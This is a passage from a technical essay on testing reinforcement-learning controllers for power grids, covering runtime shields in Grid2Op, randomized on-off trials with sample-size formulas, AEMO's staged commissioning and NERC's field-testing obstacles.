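Runtime assurance puts a simple checker between the controller and the equipment. The checker allows actions that meet fixed conditions and replaces any others with safer ones. Because it is a short rule, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a neural network. Reinforcement learning researchers call this checker a shield, and Google's cooling system has one like it.

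Malik tested a shield in Grid2Op with controllers that could do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit. The averages below are from 20 runs on a small network, each with a forced line outage.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
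|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| The same with a shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain controller's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. After an outage, doing nothing can also be unsafe, so a shield needs both a good test and a good substitute action. In the two-level version, the shield blocked only one action every four runs, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the controller's design. On a larger network, the plain controller survived every run without a shield. The results need confirmation because the paper still contains an instruction to insert the final charts.

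A more basic limitation is that the shield made its predictions with the simulator's own grid model, so this test could not show how well the shield works when its model is wrong. On a real grid, if the controller and the shield both relied on a model with the wrong threshold for the solar plant's relay, the shield could approve an action that disconnects the plant. Malik notes that real deployment would require a fast approximate model or conservative rules. An approximate model trained on the same simulator would inherit the wrong threshold.

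A checker offers independent protection if it relies on live measurements and on settings that staff have read on site. For example, it could block any further increase once the measured voltage reaches 103 percent. If the checker has to predict the voltage, engineers can subtract the model's largest known error from the relays' trip setting. If the relays trip at 108 percent and the model has been wrong by up to 2.5 points, the checker should block any action with a predicted voltage above 105.5 percent. This margin reduces the energy saving.

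Checking only one step ahead also misses problems that build slowly. A pump controller can pass a five-minute check all night while it drains a tank. When the check finally fails, shortly before the morning peak, the pumps may be too small to refill the tank in time. Malik lists prediction over several steps as future work.

### Randomized on-off periods

A controller that has run safely within narrow limits may still be no better than the old one. A randomized on-off trial compares them by having software pick at random each morning which one runs that day. DeepMind and Trane alternated days on a fixed schedule, which is nearly as good, but random assignment makes it harder for staff to move awkward maintenance to the old controller's days.

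If a result such as energy loss varies from day to day with standard deviation σ, and the new controller changes it by δ, the number of days needed in each condition is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a daily spread of 8 percent and an effect of 3 percent, n is about 112 days, so the whole trial takes a little over seven months. Detecting an effect of 1 percent would take nine times as long, about five and a half years.

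The formula assumes that days are independent. If the utility can switch controllers only once a week, days in the same week share weather and demand, and n grows by the factor

1 + (7 − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between days in a week. With a ρ of 0.3, the utility needs 314 days in each condition. Correlation can also shorten a trial if switching every day is possible. The utility groups the days into neighbouring pairs and randomizes the order within each pair, so that weather common to both days cancels out. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, 56 pairs are enough.

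Days on which the fallback took over must count toward the learned controller's result. Suppose the learned controller saves 3 percent on 102 ordinary days but hands over to the fallback on 10 hot days, when energy use is 20 percent higher under either controller. The true saving is 2.7 percent. If the developer drops the 10 hot days from the learned controller's record but keeps hot days in the conventional controller's, the saving appears to be 4.7 percent.

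The trial provides almost no information about how the learned controller would handle a once-a-decade emergency. There is about a 3 percent chance that one would occur during the controller's 112 days. If none did, the results would look the same whether the controller would have prevented a blackout or caused one. Even if one did, there would be no second emergency under the conventional controller for comparison.

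### Extending the controller in stages

Australia's method for bringing new transmission lines into service could serve as a model for extending an AI controller's powers. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid that connects South Australia, New South Wales and Victoria. *Project EnergyConnect Stage 1 and Heywood Interconnector* (AEMO, 2024) sets out tests for a new line between South Australia and New South Wales and for an upgraded older link between South Australia and Victoria.

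The programme has eight hold points, most defined by how much power flows on the two links. Before each test, engineers simulate the worst failures they consider credible. They then disturb the system, for instance by opening a line for no more than 120 seconds, and compare the measured response with the model. If the response is unexpected, they cancel the test and secure the grid. AEMO releases more capacity only after a review of the results. One stated aim is to "identify any unmodelled phenomena", which a simulation can't do.

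These tests can take years. AEMO expected to release the new line's full 150 MW within three months of starting the tests. Engineers commissioned the line in November 2024, and the capacity became available in April 2025, according to AEMO's *Project EnergyConnect Stage 2* (2026). The owners of the older link finished an upgrade to 650 MW in 2016, but by April 2024 AEMO had released only 550 MW for exports from South Australia and 600 MW for imports. The tests rely mostly on ordinary market flows, which seldom reach the link's limit. According to AEMO's *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026), the project's second stage should reach full capacity by late 2027, about a year after it starts operating, but only "if relevant market conditions exist". Similarly, a utility that wanted to extend a learned controller's use to heat waves would have to wait for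 a heat wave to test it.

Some problems appear only at a later stage. In the earlier example of voltage controllers that share a line, three were unstable together. With two, the error would be multiplied by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 each minute, so it would die out. A utility that recorded only pass or fail would approve the first two stages and discover the instability only at the third. If it measured damping at each stage, as AEMO does, it would see the voltage begin to overshoot at the second. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, and a trial on one feeder can't reproduce most such interactions.

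Incident reports from each stage should cover outages and near misses: every handover to the fallback, every blocked action and every operator intervention. These reports depend on recorders, which were too sparse during the Iberian blackout for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully, according to Digital Substation. A utility should therefore install recorders before it extends a controller's use.

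Changes to the controller should require renewed approval. AEMO's *Inter-Network Test Guidelines* (2023) include control system changes among the projects that can require new tests. A retrained controller could go back to shadow mode, then operate within narrow limits, and move through these stages faster if its choices closely match those of the approved version.

### Obstacles to field trials

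NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024), a white paper by one of its subcommittees, argues that laboratories and other substitute environments can only partly imitate a live system, and that limited trials in production are often still necessary. It names AI among the technologies to try. Many utilities would hesitate to run such trials.

The paper describes several obstacles to field trials. NERC can already approve field tests, with waivers from its standards where needed, but only as part of a project to write or revise a standard. A utility therefore has to know which gap in the standards a technology exposes before trying it. Without a waiver, it risks penalties if the trial conflicts with a rule. Auditors of the cybersecurity standards generally don't accept evidence from third parties, so the utility has to produce all of it. Utilities also have a financial disincentive,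 because they earn a return on physical assets but not on operating costs, which often include software services. Small utilities, which outnumber large ones by more than ten to one, may lack the staff to run a trial.

The subcommittee proposes a programme called RETINA, in which NERC's regional bodies would coordinate voluntary trials outside the standards process. Organizers would set the goals, duration and number of participants early, and obtain any waivers or special audits. The paper presents RETINA as a concept and covers the organization of trials in more detail than their measurements or stopping rules. It also calls for strict confidentiality about the participating utilities. If confidentiality kept failed trials out of published reports, other utilities would get too favourable a view of the technology.

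### The risk to customers

A more serious objection to field trials is that customers did not agree to be part of an experiment. Some depend on electricity for medical equipment, and most can't switch to another grid.

The usual reply is that limited exposure bounds the harm. If a controller fault cuts off a feeder with 2,000 customers for four hours, the outage totals 8,000 customer-hours. If the utility had installed the controller on 500 such feeders without a trial and the same fault struck all of them, the total would be 4 million. A trial therefore reduces the expected harm if the utility would otherwise have deployed the controller everywhere. If the utility would otherwise have kept its old controller, the trial adds risk that its expected benefit has to justify. The utility can reduce that risk by choosing feeders without hospitals, informing customers in advance and setting a rule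 for stopping early.

This reply is persuasive for a pump scheduler or a voltage controller on one feeder, as long as a failure there cannot spread. It is much weaker for a controller that disconnects customers across a region after a fault. A utility can limit how many megawatts the controller may cut, but a wrong cut could still worsen a cascading failure, which would affect everyone on the grid.

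### Matching the evidence to the unknowns

| Unknown | Evidence that would reduce it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model predicts events that nobody tuned it to match | Registered predictions | The grid's response to the new controller's actions |
| How quickly the grid's oscillations die out | Brake and probing tests in different seasons | Behaviour when damping is already poor |
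| Whether the controller copes with live data | Shadow mode | The effects of its choices |
| Whether operators catch its mistakes | Logged advice, and planted errors in a training simulator | How it performs without their filtering |
| Whether its actions help | The same disturbance with the controller on and off | Larger actions and stressed conditions |
| Whether the checker works when the model is wrong | Relay settings read on site, and bench tests with false readings | Trouble that builds over many steps |
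| Whether it saves energy on average | Randomized on-off days | Rare emergencies |
| Whether several controllers disturb one another | Staged extension, with damping measured at each stage | Larger numbers than the utility has tried |
| Whether a retrained version is still safe | A return to shadow mode and narrow limits | Conditions that did not occur during the repeat |
| What it does in a once-a-decade emergency | Recordings of severe disturbances, and years of staged operation with incident reports | Most of the question, so the fallback and limits have to stay in place |
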